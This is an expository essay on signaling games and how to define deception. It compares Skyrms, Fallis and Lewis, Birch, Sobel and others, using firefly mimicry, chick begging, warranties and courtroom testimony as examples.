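Honest signaling can also leave the parent worse off. In this example, that happens if begging costs more than 0.3, because half of the child's cost counts against the parent too. The parent would then do better if nobody begged and it kept all the food. In 1997 Carl Bergstrom and Michael Lachmann showed that costly signaling can leave both sides worse off than no signaling at all. It is hard to see how natural selection would bring a population to such a state, even if it would be stable once reached.

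Kane and Zollman tested how easily honest signaling evolves. They generated 1,000 versions of the game in which costly, honest signaling was an equilibrium and started each from 1,000 random populations. In almost half of the games, hardly any starting populations led to honest signaling.

Another objection is that a signal can be honest without being costly to honest senders. In the used-car example, the owner of a sound car pays $2,000 for a warranty, but the signal is honest because a lemon owner would have to pay $12,000. It would work just as well if the warranty cost the owner of a sound car nothing. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, argue that honest senders in general need not waste anything, as long as those who would cheat face a worse trade-off. Zachar says in an account by the HUN-REN Centre for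 Ecological Research that the question to ask is what a sender would have to give up to fake the signal. Some defenders of costly signaling accept that the cost of dishonesty keeps signals honest, and regard this as what the theory meant all along.

### Partly honest populations

If begging lowers a child's payoff by only 0.05, a healthy child gains by begging whenever its parent will respond, so complete honesty is impossible. Kevin Zollman, Carl Bergstrom and Simon Huttegger showed in 2013 that communication can still persist in similar games, in a hybrid equilibrium with both honest and dishonest senders.

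Suppose 30 children in 100 are needy. All 30 needy children beg, and so do 30 of the 70 healthy ones. A begging child is then equally likely to be needy or healthy, so feeding it is worth 0.5 × (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.3 to the parent. This equals the cost of feeding it, so parents are indifferent between feeding a begging child and not. If they feed one begging child in three, a healthy child's expected gain from begging is 0.15 ÷ 3 = 0.05. This equals the cost of begging, so healthy children are indifferent between begging and not.

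If more healthy children beg, parents who ignore begging do better and become more common, so begging pays less and the number of false beggars falls. In Kane and Zollman's model, the mix of strategies in the population circles around the hybrid equilibrium. Chisausky, Zollman and Ruxton (2025), in *Exploring the importance of stochasticity to hybrid equilibria*, added chance events to a similar game and found that populations still reached the hybrid equilibrium but fluctuated irregularly around it. They suggest that these fluctuations could help biologists detect hybrid equilibria in nature.

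When Kane and Zollman let the children in their model use both a low-cost signal and a costly one, the hybrid equilibrium was more likely to evolve than costly honesty in the vast majority of games. The hybrid equilibrium was hard to reach only when the low-cost signal cost almost nothing. But they drew the costs and benefits at random, so their results don't show how often either outcome occurs in real species.

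Field evidence is harder to interpret. Hugh Drummond, who studies blue-footed boobies, told Quanta Magazine that parents sometimes ignore an intensely begging chick for up to 20 minutes and then suddenly feed it. This looks like the partial responsiveness the model predicts, but the parents may just be waiting until the food is digested enough to bring up.

### When the players have nothing in common

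A healthy chick has some reason to spare its parent, because they share genes. *When Less is More* (Vieira and Fontanari, 2025) studies a game in which the sender and receiver have directly opposed interests. The sender sees the result of a coin toss and can report it truthfully or lie, at no cost either way. The receiver believes the report or assumes the opposite.

| | Receiver believes | Receiver disbelieves |
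|---|---|---|
| Sender lies | Sender wins | Receiver wins |
| Sender tells the truth | Receiver wins | Sender wins |

A sender gains *b*ₛ by winning and loses *c*ₛ by losing, while a receiver gains *b*ᵣ or loses *c*ᵣ. Each player's stake is the total *b* + *c* for their role. Vieira and Fontanari suggest that a variant of the game could describe mimicking butterflies and the birds that hunt them.

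In an infinitely large population, the replicator dynamics produce an endless cycle. Suppose that 60 percent of senders lie and 60 percent of receivers believe them. Lying has a higher payoff than honesty because most receivers believe, so the share of liars grows. Because most senders lie, receivers do better by disbelieving, and believers soon become a minority. Honesty then does better than lying. Once most senders are honest, receivers do better by believing again, and the cycle repeats.

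Vieira and Fontanari also simulated finite populations, where each player sometimes compares its payoff with that of another player in the same role. If the other did better, the player copies its strategy with a probability that rises with the difference in payoffs. Chance eventually eliminates one of the two strategies in one role. Players in the other role can then adapt to opponents that no longer change. For example, if the liars die out first, all receivers eventually believe and are always right. If the believers die out first, senders win by telling the truth to receivers who never believe them.

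The role with more at stake usually loses. Its payoff differences are larger, so its members copy one another faster and are more likely to settle on a single strategy first. Each role wins half the time when the stakes are equal, but if they differ, the role with less at stake becomes almost certain to win as the population grows. The time this takes increases only in proportion to population size.

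The victory is permanent only because the model assumes that nobody ever tries a strategy that has died out. In a population of honest senders and trusting receivers, a single new liar would do better than every other sender, and lying would spread again. Real populations produce such liars through mutation or experiment. Vieira and Fontanari interpret their result as favoring subtle, low-risk manipulation over high-stakes deception, and they apply this to disinformation on social media. The model has no social networks and no way for a sender to be subtle, so this application is at best an analogy.

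### Heredity in place of intention and commitment

A *Photuris* firefly can lure her victim without any idea of what he believes. Females whose flashes attracted more males ate better and left more offspring, which inherited the flash. This history explains why she flashes as she does, much as the thief-catcher's intention explains why he packs his bag in Kant's example. Whether this history is enough to make the flash deceptive depends on how one defines deception.

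Heredity also partly commits an animal to its signal. A butterfly can't change its wings when it sees a bird, so its signal is fixed before the encounter, and birds have learned or evolved to respond according to how often that signal is true. A drongo is less constrained because it can choose a new call on the spot.

But natural selection doesn't lead to the rule that would be best for senders as a group. In the begging example, 3/7 of healthy children beg, the same rate of false signals that the prosecutor chose for his investigation. He gets a conviction in all 60 cases, while only 20 of the 60 begging children get food. If slightly fewer healthy children begged, parents would do best to feed every beggar, and nearly 60 children would eat. But the children have no way to hold to that lower rate. Once parents feed every beggar, a healthy child gains 0.15 by begging and loses only 0.05,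 so false begging spreads until parents no longer feed every beggar.

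## When is a signal deceptive if nobody intends anything?

A definition of deception that covers the *Photuris* firefly's flash cannot require intentions. In his 2010 book *Signals*, Skyrms proposed a definition that uses only probabilities and payoffs. A message is misleading if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. A misleading message is deceptive if senders send it systematically and benefit at the receiver's expense.

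The probabilities are the chances of each state given the message. They exist even if the receiver is a bacterium, so they need not be anyone's beliefs. Skyrms decides who benefits and who loses by comparing each party's payoff with what it would have got if the receiver had known the true state.

### Land, water or beach

Fallis and Lewis test this definition on one of Skyrms's own games, recast as a story about an imaginary species. Females are terrestrial, amphibious or purely aquatic, in equal numbers. A male chooses where to mate but can't see which type of female he has met. The first number in each cell is the female's payoff and the second is the male's.

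| Female's type | Dry land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| 2. Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| 3. Aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

Males and aquatic females both do best when aquatic females mate in the water. Terrestrial and amphibious females do best on the beach, but a male who knew their type would take a terrestrial female to dry land and an amphibious one to the water. Suppose these two types send the same message, in effect "I am terrestrial or amphibious", and aquatic females send a different one. A male who gets the first message would have an average payoff of 5 on dry land, 5 in the water and 8 on the beach, so he goes to the beach. Every female then gets a payoff of 10.

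By Skyrms's definition, an amphibious female who sends this message deceives the male. The message raises the probability that she is terrestrial from 1/3 to 1/2, although she is not. She gets a payoff of 10 instead of the 2 she would get if he knew her type, and he gets 8 instead of 10.

Whether males gain or lose from this system depends on the baseline. They average 8.7 under it. They would average 10 if they always knew the female's type, but only 6.7 if females sent no messages, because they would then always choose the water. So compared with no messages, males gain on average from messages that, on Skyrms's definition, deceive them two times in three.

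### Learning where the ball isn't

Fallis and Lewis deny that the message misleads the male. They compare him to a woman watching a street performer who has hidden a ball under one of three cups. If she turns over the third cup and finds it empty, the probability of each remaining cup rises from 1/3 to 1/2. One of those two cups is also empty, so a false state has become more probable. Her probabilities have changed exactly as the male's have, but she has plainly learned something about where the ball is.

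Skyrms's test counts evidence as misleading if it makes a false state more probable. This is a general problem when there are three or more states, because ruling out one false state makes all the others more probable, including the other false ones. The test can even count both a change and its reversal as misleading. Suppose state 1 is true and all three states start at a probability of 1/3. Evidence that raises states 1 and 2 to 2/5 each and lowers state 3 to 1/5 counts as misleading because it makes state 2 more probable. Evidence that then restores the original probabilities also counts as misleading because it makes state 3 more probable.

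The objection also undermines Skyrms's answer to Kant, who argued that lying whenever it is advantageous would be self-defeating if everyone did it. Skyrms modified the mating game so that every message works like "type 1 or type 2", and concluded that universal deception can be an equilibrium. Fallis replies in *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception* (2015) that these messages only leave the receiver less informed than she could have been. Kant would not have called that deception, so the example doesn't refute him.

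### How far from the truth?

Fallis and Lewis keep Skyrms's idea that a misleading message moves the receiver away from the truth, but they judge the distance by the accuracy of all the receiver's probabilities together. There are several measures of accuracy. The logarithmic rule depends only on the probability of the true state. The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between each state's probability and its truth value (1 for the true state and 0 for the others). Fallis and Lewis don't choose between the measures, because their examples come out the same under each.

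The table applies both to a male who has met an amphibious female.

| What he receives | Probabilities of types 1, 2 and 3 | Probability of the truth | Brier score (0 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| "Type 1 or type 2" | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| "Type 1", when some females swap types | 7/9, 2/9, 0 | 0.22 | 1.21 |

The last row comes from another equilibrium of the same game. Seven in nine terrestrial females send "type 1" and the rest send "type 2", while amphibious females send them in the reverse proportions. A male who receives "type 1" would average 7.8 on dry land but is sure of 8 at the beach, so he goes there. He also goes to the beach after "type 2". Every female again gets 10 and has no reason to change her signal. Fallis and Lewis conclude that an amphibious female who sends "type 1" deceives the male, because she makes his probabilities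 less accurate and gets the highest payoff she could.

This verdict is less secure than they suggest. Whatever the female's type, males go to the same places in both equilibria, and each player's payoff is the same in both. The swapped messages make a male's probabilities less accurate but don't change what he does. If benefiting from a misleading message means gaining from the receiver's error, the amphibious female doesn't benefit, since the honest but vague message would give her the same payoff.

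### Benefits that explain

The sender's benefit is supposed to show that the receiver's error is not an accident. Fallis and Lewis argue that it may not show this when the benefit is measured against Skyrms's baseline.

In their second game, all females are terrestrial or amphibious. An amphibious female gets 4 on dry land, 0 in the water and 12 on the beach. Some amphibious females send a message that usually comes from terrestrial ones, so the male takes them to dry land and they get 4. If he knew their type, he would choose the water and they would get 0, so they benefit by Skyrms's standard. But both types send another message equally often, so the male learns nothing about type from it and chooses the beach. Amphibious females in this population average 4.5, which is more than the misleading message earns them, so that message becomes rarer under the replicator dynamics. The supposed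 benefit therefore doesn't help explain why they send it.

Skyrms's baseline can also miss deception. In a third game, the species has only two messages so far, one for terrestrial females and one for everybody else. An amphibious female who sends the second gets 2, because the male goes to the beach, but she gets 5 if she falsely sends the first. False claims therefore spread, and they mislead the males while they are still fairly rare. Skyrms's definition doesn't count them as deceptive because the female would get 10 if the male knew her type.

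Fallis and Lewis don't offer a complete replacement for the baseline. They count a misleading message as deceptive if it is part of an equilibrium or if selection is making it more common. By that standard, the lemon owner who offers the short warranty does deceive his buyer, because his misleading offer is part of an equilibrium.

They also drop the requirement that the receiver lose something. People tell white lies to spare others embarrassment, and a loss to the receiver doesn't explain why the sender sends the message. Skyrms was undecided about this requirement and thought that little depended on it.

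### Two rival definitions

In a 2011 review of Skyrms's book, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith suggested looking at what would happen if a use of a message became more common. Some uses give receivers a reason to keep responding as they do, but he counts a use as deceptive if it would eventually lead them to stop. The drongo's false alarms fit this description well, because babblers would ignore its alarms if too many were false.

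Fallis and Lewis turn the idea into a test of whether the receiver's best response would ever change if senders became more likely to send a message in a given state. Their counterexamples come from the population that swaps types. If every amphibious female sent "type 1", the beach would still be the male's best choice, so the test doesn't count her false claim as deceptive. It does count her true claim as deceptive, because if more than eight in nine amphibious females sent "type 2", that message would become reliable enough for males to choose the water instead. The second counterexample, about the true claim, is better because the first works only if the swapped messages are deceptive, which Godfrey-Smith could deny.

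Gregory McWhirter compares each sender with the rest of the population in *Behavioural Deception and Formal Models of Communication* (2016). A sender misuses a message if a receiver who knew it came from her would consider the true state more probable, and some false state less probable, than a receiver who thought it came from an average sender. For example, most people say "I am innocent" only when it is true, so a guilty person who says it misuses it. Misuse is deception when it benefits the sender and harms the receiver.

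On this definition, nobody in the type-swapping population deceives anyone, because every female follows the same strategy and so matches the average. Fallis and Lewis regard this verdict as a mistake, although the case has the same weakness as their first counterexample to Godfrey-Smith. They also point out that a sender can misuse a message by being unusually informative. Suppose a message usually moves the receiver's probabilities from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5), but one sender never sends it in state 3. When she sends it in state 1, her message meets both conditions for misuse, yet it moves the receiver toward the truth.

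McWhirter's dissertation, *Deception and Formal Models of Communication*, applies the definition to begging by chicks and bluffing by mantis shrimp. It also concludes, against Kant, that universal deception is possible in equilibrium, so whether Kant was right depends partly on which definition of deception one accepts.

### Can a fair arrangement be deceptive?

In *Deception as Cooperation* (2019), Martínez objects to judging messages one at a time. A sender and a receiver jointly create a channel, which determines how likely each action is in each state. They care about the channel and use messages only to build it.

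The mating game has one equilibrium that is best for females and another that is best for males. In the first, females don't reveal whether they are type 1 or type 2, and males take both to the beach. In the second, terrestrial females send one message and all other females send another, and males choose dry land or water, never the beach.

| Arrangement | Females' average payoff | Males' average payoff |
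|---|---|---|
| Best equilibrium for females | 10 | 8.7 |
| Halfway between them | 7.3 | 9.3 |
| Best equilibrium for males | 4.7 | 10 |

Both equilibria carry 0.92 bits of information from states to actions, whereas identifying one of three equally likely types would take 1.58 bits. So females in the first equilibrium convey enough information for the males' purposes, but about the wrong distinction. Martínez argues that if these females manipulate the males by withholding the information the males need, then males in the second equilibrium manipulate the females by withholding the beach.

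An impartial designer might choose the halfway arrangement. In Martínez's version, 70 percent of terrestrial females and 30 percent of amphibious females send a message that leads to the beach. The other terrestrial females send one that leads to dry land, and the other amphibious females send one that leads to the water, as do all aquatic females. When an amphibious female sends the beach message, the probability that she is amphibious falls from 1/3 to 0.3 and the probability that she is terrestrial rises to 0.7. The message is misleading by Skyrms's test and by Fallis and Lewis's, and it gets her a payoff of 10 instead of 2, so it is deceptive even though the arrangement is built to serve both sides equally.

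The writer Zack Davis describes another way to reach the same compromise in *Comment on “Deception as Cooperation”* (2021). In his version, females sometimes reveal their exact type and sometimes send only "type 1 or type 2". If females of types 1 and 2 send the exact message half the time and the vague one half the time, the average payoffs are again 7.3 and 9.3, but every message makes the male's probabilities more accurate. Skyrms's definition still counts the vague message as deceptive, but Fallis and Lewis's doesn't, so Martínez's objection applies to their definition only if the designer chooses to build the channel out of misleading messages.

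Davis accepts that senders and receivers have different interests in what to communicate, but still distinguishes messages shaped to reflect the world from messages shaped to control what others do. A method based only on the payoffs from the whole channel can't show this difference.

### When the receiver expects the mimic

The firefly is a harder case for Fallis and Lewis's definition. Davis's essay *Maybe Lying Can’t Exist?!* gives a version with numbers. A patch of forest contains a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6 and nothing of interest with probability 1/2. At first only mates flash, so a flash makes a male certain that he has found one. When the first predator imitates the flash, his probability of a predator falls from 1/6 to 0 even though a predator is there. This is misleading under every definition based on accuracy.

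Suppose all the predators come to imitate the flash and males adapt. A flash now means a mate with probability 2/3 and a predator with probability 1/3. When a predator flashes, the male's probability of a predator doubles from 1/6 to 1/3, because the flash correctly rules out an empty patch, just as turning over the third cup ruled out a place for the ball. The mimic has moved the male closer to the truth, but he still flies over and gets eaten.

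Fallis and Lewis accepted this result in their 2019 paper. They called the mimic sneaky but denied that its flash is deceptive once males have adapted. This is a serious problem for their view, because biologists treat mimicry as a central example of deception. It would also be strange if liars could stop deceiving people just by lying so often that everyone expects it.

Whether the flash counts as misleading can also depend on how accuracy is measured. Suppose that only half of the predators imitate the flash, so that it means a mate with probability 0.8 and a predator with probability 0.2. A male who faces a predator then gives the truth a probability of 1/5, up from 1/6 before the flash, so by the logarithmic rule the flash has informed him. But his Brier score gets worse, rising from 1.06 to 1.28, because he now gives a mate a probability of 0.8.

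A reader's comment on Davis's essay gives a similar example. Someone is looking for an object that is equally likely to be north, south, east or west. Two-thirds of witnesses help her, and the rest send her the opposite way. The object is in the north, and a hostile witness says "south". Her probability of north rises from 1/4 to 1/3, because she knows that some witnesses lie. But her probability of south rises to 2/3, so she walks away from the object. The lie again counts as informative under the logarithmic rule, but the Brier score worsens from 0.75 to 0.89. Because the two measures disagree in cases like these, Fallis and Lewis can't stay neutral between them.

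### What the signal means

One approach is to distinguish what a message makes probable from what it means. Skyrms and Barrett (2019), in *Propositional content in signals*, point out that if the firefly's flash simply means "mate or hungry predator", it can never be false. By the same reasoning, a vendor of fake watches who says "This is a genuine Rolex" would be telling the truth, because the sentence would mean only that he is the kind of person who says it.

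One proposal is to take a message's meaning from the situations in which sender and receiver have a common interest. When a *Photinus* female is ready to mate, she and a male searching for her both gain if he finds her, so her flash means that a mate is here. A predator that sends the same flash is sending a false message, however many predators do so. Likewise, "wolf" still means a wolf no matter how often the boy in the fable cries it falsely.

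Other theories of meaning lead to the same conclusion. To find what a message means, Nicholas Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao look for the states in which it leaves both parties better off than they would be without it. For the flash, the only such state is the presence of a receptive *Photinus* female. Jonathan Birch suggested in 2014 that a message means what it would convey in the nearest equilibrium in which senders fully reveal the state.

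In *Animal deception and the content of signals*, Fallis and Lewis (2021) revise their earlier account and count mimicry as deception. They still hold that the male learns something true, namely that he has met either a mate or a mimic, but they now let a message's content depend on which senders are "okay with honesty". A receptive *Photinus* female loses nothing if the male knows what she is, while a *Photuris* female would lose her meal. The flash therefore gets its meaning from the *Photinus* female, and the *Photuris* female uses it falsely. They argue that earlier theories of meaning wrongly count some cases of withholding information as deception, and they intend theirs to avoid this.

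Davis prefers Skyrms and Barrett's explanation, but cares less about which cases deserve the word "deceptive" than about the fact that the predator's flash depends on the mate's flash, and not the other way around. Davis compares a lie to a hole, which can exist only in some material. If too many predators flash, males stop responding, and the predators no longer have a signal to exploit.

### Exploiting a habit

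In *Altruistic Deception*, Birch (2019) tries to explain the same dependence without giving the signal a false meaning, on the grounds that animal signals have definite meanings only in special circumstances. Birch calls a signal deceptive if two conditions hold. First, the receiver responds as it does because that response benefits receivers in some other state, which the signal makes more probable. Second, the signal is part of a strategy that selection has maintained at least partly because of this response.

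Male fireflies fly toward flashes because doing so led their ancestors to mates. Flying toward predators never benefited them. This explanation holds however many predators a male should expect, so the mimic still exploits him. The signal "type 1 or type 2" isn't deceptive, because the male benefits from going to the beach in both states. The definition also doesn't count a sender as deceptive if it is vague only because it has too few signals to distinguish all the states.

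| Definition | "Type 1 or type 2" | False "type 1" among females who swap types | Mimic that males expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skyrms (2010) | Deceptive | Deceptive | Deceptive |
| Fallis and Lewis (2019) | Not deceptive | Deceptive | Not deceptive |
| McWhirter (2016) | Not deceptive | Not deceptive | Deceptive |
| Birch (2019) | Not deceptive | Not deceptive | Deceptive |

Birch's definition doesn't require the receiver to lose anything, so it allows for an animal equivalent of the white lie. Pied babblers, which lose food to drongos' false alarms, may deceive their own young in this way. Adults give a purring call when they bring food, and nestlings learn to associate the call with food. Soon after the young leave the nest, adults also purr when they have no food, especially in the minutes after an alarm. The fledglings come toward them and away from the predator, which may save their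 lives. They respond because the call has meant food before, so by Birch's definition the adults deceive them.

### Deception as a kind of mimicry

*Deception as Mimicry* (Artiga and Paternotte, 2023) is the main reply since 2021. In their view, a trait is deceptive if its function is to produce a false representation in the receiver by partly copying something that would produce the same representation. The function of a stick insect's shape, for example, is to make a predator represent a twig. A human lie partly copies what an honest speaker would say, and its function comes from the speaker's intention instead of natural selection.

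Artiga and Paternotte's definition of deception covers cases that signaling games handle badly, such as the stick insect, which arguably sends no signal at all, and people who deceive with the truth. For example, someone who knows that a listener distrusts him can truthfully tell her that a road is dangerous so that she will think it is safe. Artiga and Paternotte argue that definitions based on games tend to fail because the games include payoffs and probabilities but usually not how the receiver represents the world. Their definition also does not count the resemblance between monarch and viceroy butterflies as deceptive. Both taste bad, so a bird that confuses them misses a distinction but doesn't get anything important wrong.

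Artiga and Paternotte's account requires a theory of what a moth or a bacterium represents, but they don't choose one. They allow several, including Skyrms and Barrett's. Whether bacteria can deceive one another then depends on whether they represent anything. *A functional analysis of self-deception* extends a similar approach by using one definition for deception in animals, deception between people and self-deception.

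The accounts disagree again about mimics that live where the species they copy is absent. If no honest sender is left, sender and receiver may have no common interest in any situation, and Skyrms and Barrett acknowledge that their method then gives the signal no meaning. Birch can still call the mimic deceptive, as long as receivers respond because of what the signal once led them to.

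## How do lying, deception and harm come apart?

Unlike fireflies, people use words whose meanings both parties already accept. A speaker can say something false without misleading anyone, or mislead someone without doing any harm. Sobel therefore defines lying by what a message means, deception by what the receiver then believes, and damage by what she then does.

### Lies

Sobel assumes that for every set of states there is a message that both parties understand to mean "the state is in this set". The message is a lie if the true state is outside the set, true if it is inside, and the whole truth if the set contains only the true state. The definition doesn't require any intention to deceive, so an ironic remark usually counts as a lie.

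People seem to judge whether a statement is a lie mainly by whether the speaker believes it is false. Linda Coleman and Paul Kay asked people to judge eight stories that differed in whether a statement was false, whether the speaker believed it was false, and whether the speaker meant to deceive. The four stories people most often called lies were the four in which the speaker believed the statement was false.

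The number of lies a sender tells is a poor measure of how much the receiver learns. In the damages case, a witness who names a random figure from the right range almost always lies, but the judge learns as much from him as from a witness who truthfully states the range. Sobel shows that every informative cheap-talk equilibrium has a version in which the sender sometimes lies, while Crawford and Sobel's interval equilibria also have a version in which he never does.

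### Further from the truth than necessary

A receiver who is unsure of the state always has somewhat inaccurate beliefs, and it would be too harsh to blame the sender for all of that inaccuracy. Sobel compares a message with the other messages the sender could have sent. Write μ(*m*) for the receiver's probabilities after message *m*. The message is *deceptive* if there is another message *n*, which leaves the true state some probability, such that

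μ(*m*) = *p* × μ(*n*) + (1 − *p*) × ρ

Here *p* is at least 0 and less than 1, and ρ is a probability distribution that gives the true state zero probability. The receiver's beliefs after *m* are thus a mixture of ρ and what she would have believed after *n*.

The message is *strongly deceptive* if some *n* leads to different beliefs and

μ(*n*) = *p* × μ(*m*) + (1 − *p*) × certainty of the true state

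In this case, sending *n* instead would have moved her beliefs in a straight line toward the truth.

Sobel's example has two states and two messages. The sender always sends B in state 1, and in state 0 he sometimes sends A and sometimes B. Used-car sellers do the same with the short warranty, which comes with every sound car and some of the lemons. The buyer's probabilities for a lemon and a sound car are (0.5, 0.5) after a warranty and (1, 0) without one. If the car is a lemon, the warranty meets both definitions:

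(0.5, 0.5) = 0.5 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 1)

(1, 0) = 0 × (0.5, 0.5) + 1 × (1, 0)

The owner of a sound car offers the same warranty but deceives nobody. The buyer is left only half convinced that the car is sound, but without the warranty she would be sure it was a lemon. Neither he nor the lemon's owner lies, because a warranty is not, by convention, a statement about the car's condition.

With two states, the two definitions always agree. With three, they may not. Take the street performer again, and suppose the ball is under the first cup. He can turn over the empty third cup or do nothing, and if he does nothing, the woman watching keeps her even odds. Doing nothing is deceptive because

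(1/3, 1/3, 1/3) = 2/3 × (1/2, 1/2, 0) + 1/3 × (0, 0, 1)

Turning over the third cup isn't strongly deceptive. It makes the second cup more likely, whereas a straight move from even odds toward the truth would make the second and third cups less likely by the same amount.

### Deception between rational players

The seller of a lemon can deceive the buyer even though she reasons correctly, because he knows the car is a lemon and she doesn't.

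A sender with finitely many messages can always avoid deception by picking the message after which the receiver assigns the true state the highest probability. This works because, under both formulas, a message is deceptive only if another message would lead the receiver to assign the true state a higher probability. This choice may lose the sender a sale. The sender also deceives no one in a babbling equilibrium, where every message leads to the same beliefs, or in a separating equilibrium, where the receiver learns the state.

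Sobel's definition has the same problem with fireflies as Fallis and Lewis's 2019 account. Once all predators imitate the mating flash and males expect this, a male who sees no flash will conclude that no predator is there. A predator that flashes therefore gives the male the most accurate belief it can, so it doesn't deceive him by Sobel's definition.

Whether a message counts as deceptive can also depend on how receivers would interpret messages that nobody sends. In the pooling equilibrium, no seller offers a warranty, and buyers would take one as a sign of a lemon. The owner of a lemon therefore deceives buyers by not offering one. If buyers ignored warranties, sellers would still offer none, but nobody would be deceiving anyone.

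### Four messages compared

A message is *damaging* if another message would have led the receiver to an action that was better for her in the true state. The table applies the three definitions to courtroom cases.

| Message | Lie? | Deceptive? | Damaging? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A witness adds $40,000 to the true loss, and the judge subtracts it | Yes | No | No |
| A plaintiff who lost $200,000 tells a credulous judge that he lost "at least $200,000" | No | Yes | Yes |
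| A character witness calls a guilty man innocent, but the judge would have acquitted him anyway | Yes | Yes | No |
| A witness puts a $190,000 loss "between $180,000 and $510,000" | No | No | Yes |

The first case comes from Kartik's model of lying costs. Sobel gives as examples sellers' inflated claims and generous letters of recommendation, and notes that people sometimes call such lies "puffery". In this case, an honest witness would mislead the judge. If the loss were $300,000 and the witness said so, the judge would still subtract the usual $40,000 and award $260,000.

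In the second case, the judge takes the plaintiff at his word and considers every loss from $200,000 to $1 million equally likely. She awards the average, $600,000. He has said nothing false, but he could have told her the exact figure. Truth can also deceive someone who expects a lie. *Deceived while Rational* (Crawford, 2019) retells an episode from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, in which General Kongming lights fires along the road where he waits in ambush. His enemy Cao Cao takes the fires for a trick, chooses that road and is caught.

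The character witness can deceive the judge without affecting her verdict. Suppose he vouches for three in seven innocent defendants and one in nine guilty ones, and otherwise stays silent. The judge's probability of guilt is then 0.1 if he vouches and 0.4 if he doesn't, and she acquits either way. Sobel also allows for deception that helps the receiver, and suggests a doctor who withholds details of a terminal diagnosis may be an example.

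In the last case, the judge awards $345,000, which is $155,000 too much. If the witness had claimed the next range down, she would have awarded $95,000, which is $95,000 too little. But he doesn't deceive her, because every other range he could have claimed excludes the true loss. His true claim leads to a larger error than the next range down would whenever the loss is less than $40,000 above one of the three boundaries between ranges, which is 12 percent of the time.

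The judge knows that some of the witness's messages will damage her in this way, but she can't tell which. She could protect herself only by ignoring him, which would raise her typical error from $115,000 to $289,000. A rule against all damaging messages could therefore leave her worse off if it silenced the witness.

Sobel's definition of deception is also limited because it treats all false states alike. In this example, a belief that the loss is $170,000 counts as no closer to the truth than a belief that it is $900,000. Sobel suggests that another definition could account for distance from the truth when states have a natural order.

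### When must deception do harm?

Sobel proves that a strongly deceptive message damages the receiver whatever her preferences, as long as she responds optimally to her beliefs and the message makes a difference to her choice. (More exactly, no action that is best for her after *m* may also be best after *n*.)

When her beliefs move straight toward the truth, the only change in her decision is that she gives more weight to how each action performs in the true state and less to how it performs on average under her old beliefs. So she won't switch to an action that does worse in the true state. Such an action would have to do better under her old beliefs to make up for it, and then she would already have chosen it.

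Any lie that changes what a credulous receiver does will therefore harm her. Telling her the whole truth would have made her certain of the true state, so the lie is strongly deceptive.

Ordinary deception carries no such guarantee. Suppose the woman watching the cups is offered a bet that pays her $1 if the ball is under the first cup, costs her $2 if it is under the second and pays her $4 if it is under the third. She thinks each cup is equally likely, so the bet is worth $1 on average and she accepts. The ball is under the first cup, so she wins $1. If the performer had shown her that the third cup was empty, the bet would have been worth −$0.50 on average and she would have refused it, so his deceptive silence left her $1 better off.

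If a message *n* would not have moved the receiver's beliefs straight toward the truth from where *m* left them, she does better after *m* than after *n* in at least one decision of this kind. So only strong deception can harm the receiver regardless of what she wants.

Sobel's result for ordinary deception is weaker. Suppose the woman wins a prize only if she names the right cup. For any deceptive message, there is another message after which she would do at least as well. The other message makes the odds of the true cup against each other cup at least as high as the deceptive message does. So if she would name the true cup after the deceptive message, naming it is also a best choice after the other one.

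When the sender and receiver have identical payoffs, no equilibrium message is damaging. If the sender saw that another message would help the receiver more, he would send it because it would help him too.

### Compared with what?

Skyrms asks what would have happened if the receiver had known the true state, and Sobel asks what would have happened after another message. One could also compare the receiver's beliefs after the message with her prior, and call the message deceptive if it made her less accurate.

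Offering a warranty on a lemon is deceptive relative to both the prior and Sobel's baseline. The warranty lowers the buyer's probability that the car is a lemon from 0.7 to 0.5, and without the warranty that probability would have risen to 1. The two baselines can give different answers for partial disclosure. A seller who admits to one of a car's two faults may leave the buyer better informed than she was, in which case he doesn't deceive her relative to the prior. By Sobel's standard, he still deceives her if he could have revealed both faults and she would have believed him.

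Sobel has two objections to the prior baseline, which a hostile judge can illustrate. She begins with a probability of guilt of 0.3, but holds everything the defendant does against him. If he protests his innocence, she raises it to 0.5, and if he stays silent, she raises it to 0.6. Relative to her prior, an innocent defendant deceives her whatever he does. By Sobel's definition, only his silence is deceptive. If she went to 0.6 in both cases, the prior baseline would still make him a deceiver, although nothing he did had any influence on her. (No rational judge could respond in either way, because her posteriors would not average to her prior.)

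These are good reasons not to rely on the prior alone, but Sobel's baseline is demanding. It counts a helpful but incomplete answer as deceptive whenever the speaker could have given a complete and credible one. The choice of baseline will also matter for the prosecutor, who tells the judge more than she knew but less than he could have found out.

The US Federal Trade Commission's 1983 *Policy Statement on Deception* covers claims and omissions that are likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and to affect their decisions. Sobel points out that because this test requires an effect on decisions, it is closer to his definition of damage than to his definition of deception.

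### Is an imprecise belief a false one?

In *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007) use "deception" more narrowly, to mean creating false beliefs through communication and exploiting them. They count a belief as false only if it is inconsistent with the prior and the sender's actual strategy, so nobody deceives anybody in an ordinary equilibrium. The lemon buyer's belief is imprecise but not incorrect. They say the same of a poker player whose opponent is bluffing, while Sobel counts bluffs as deceptive.

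In one model, some receivers are credulous. Suppose an analyst wants investors' average estimate of a share's value to be $4 too high. If a quarter of investors take his figure literally and the rest understand what he is doing, he overstates the value by $16. Only the sophisticated investors subtract the $16, so the average estimate is $4 too high. If only a tenth were credulous, he would overstate the value by $40. The same message therefore deceives only the credulous investors and is harmless puffery to the rest.

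If all investors were sophisticated, a bank would gain by separating its analysts from its investment bankers, because the conflict of interest would only make the analysts' advice less informative. If some investors are credulous, the bank can profit from the conflict and may not separate the two groups unless regulators require it.

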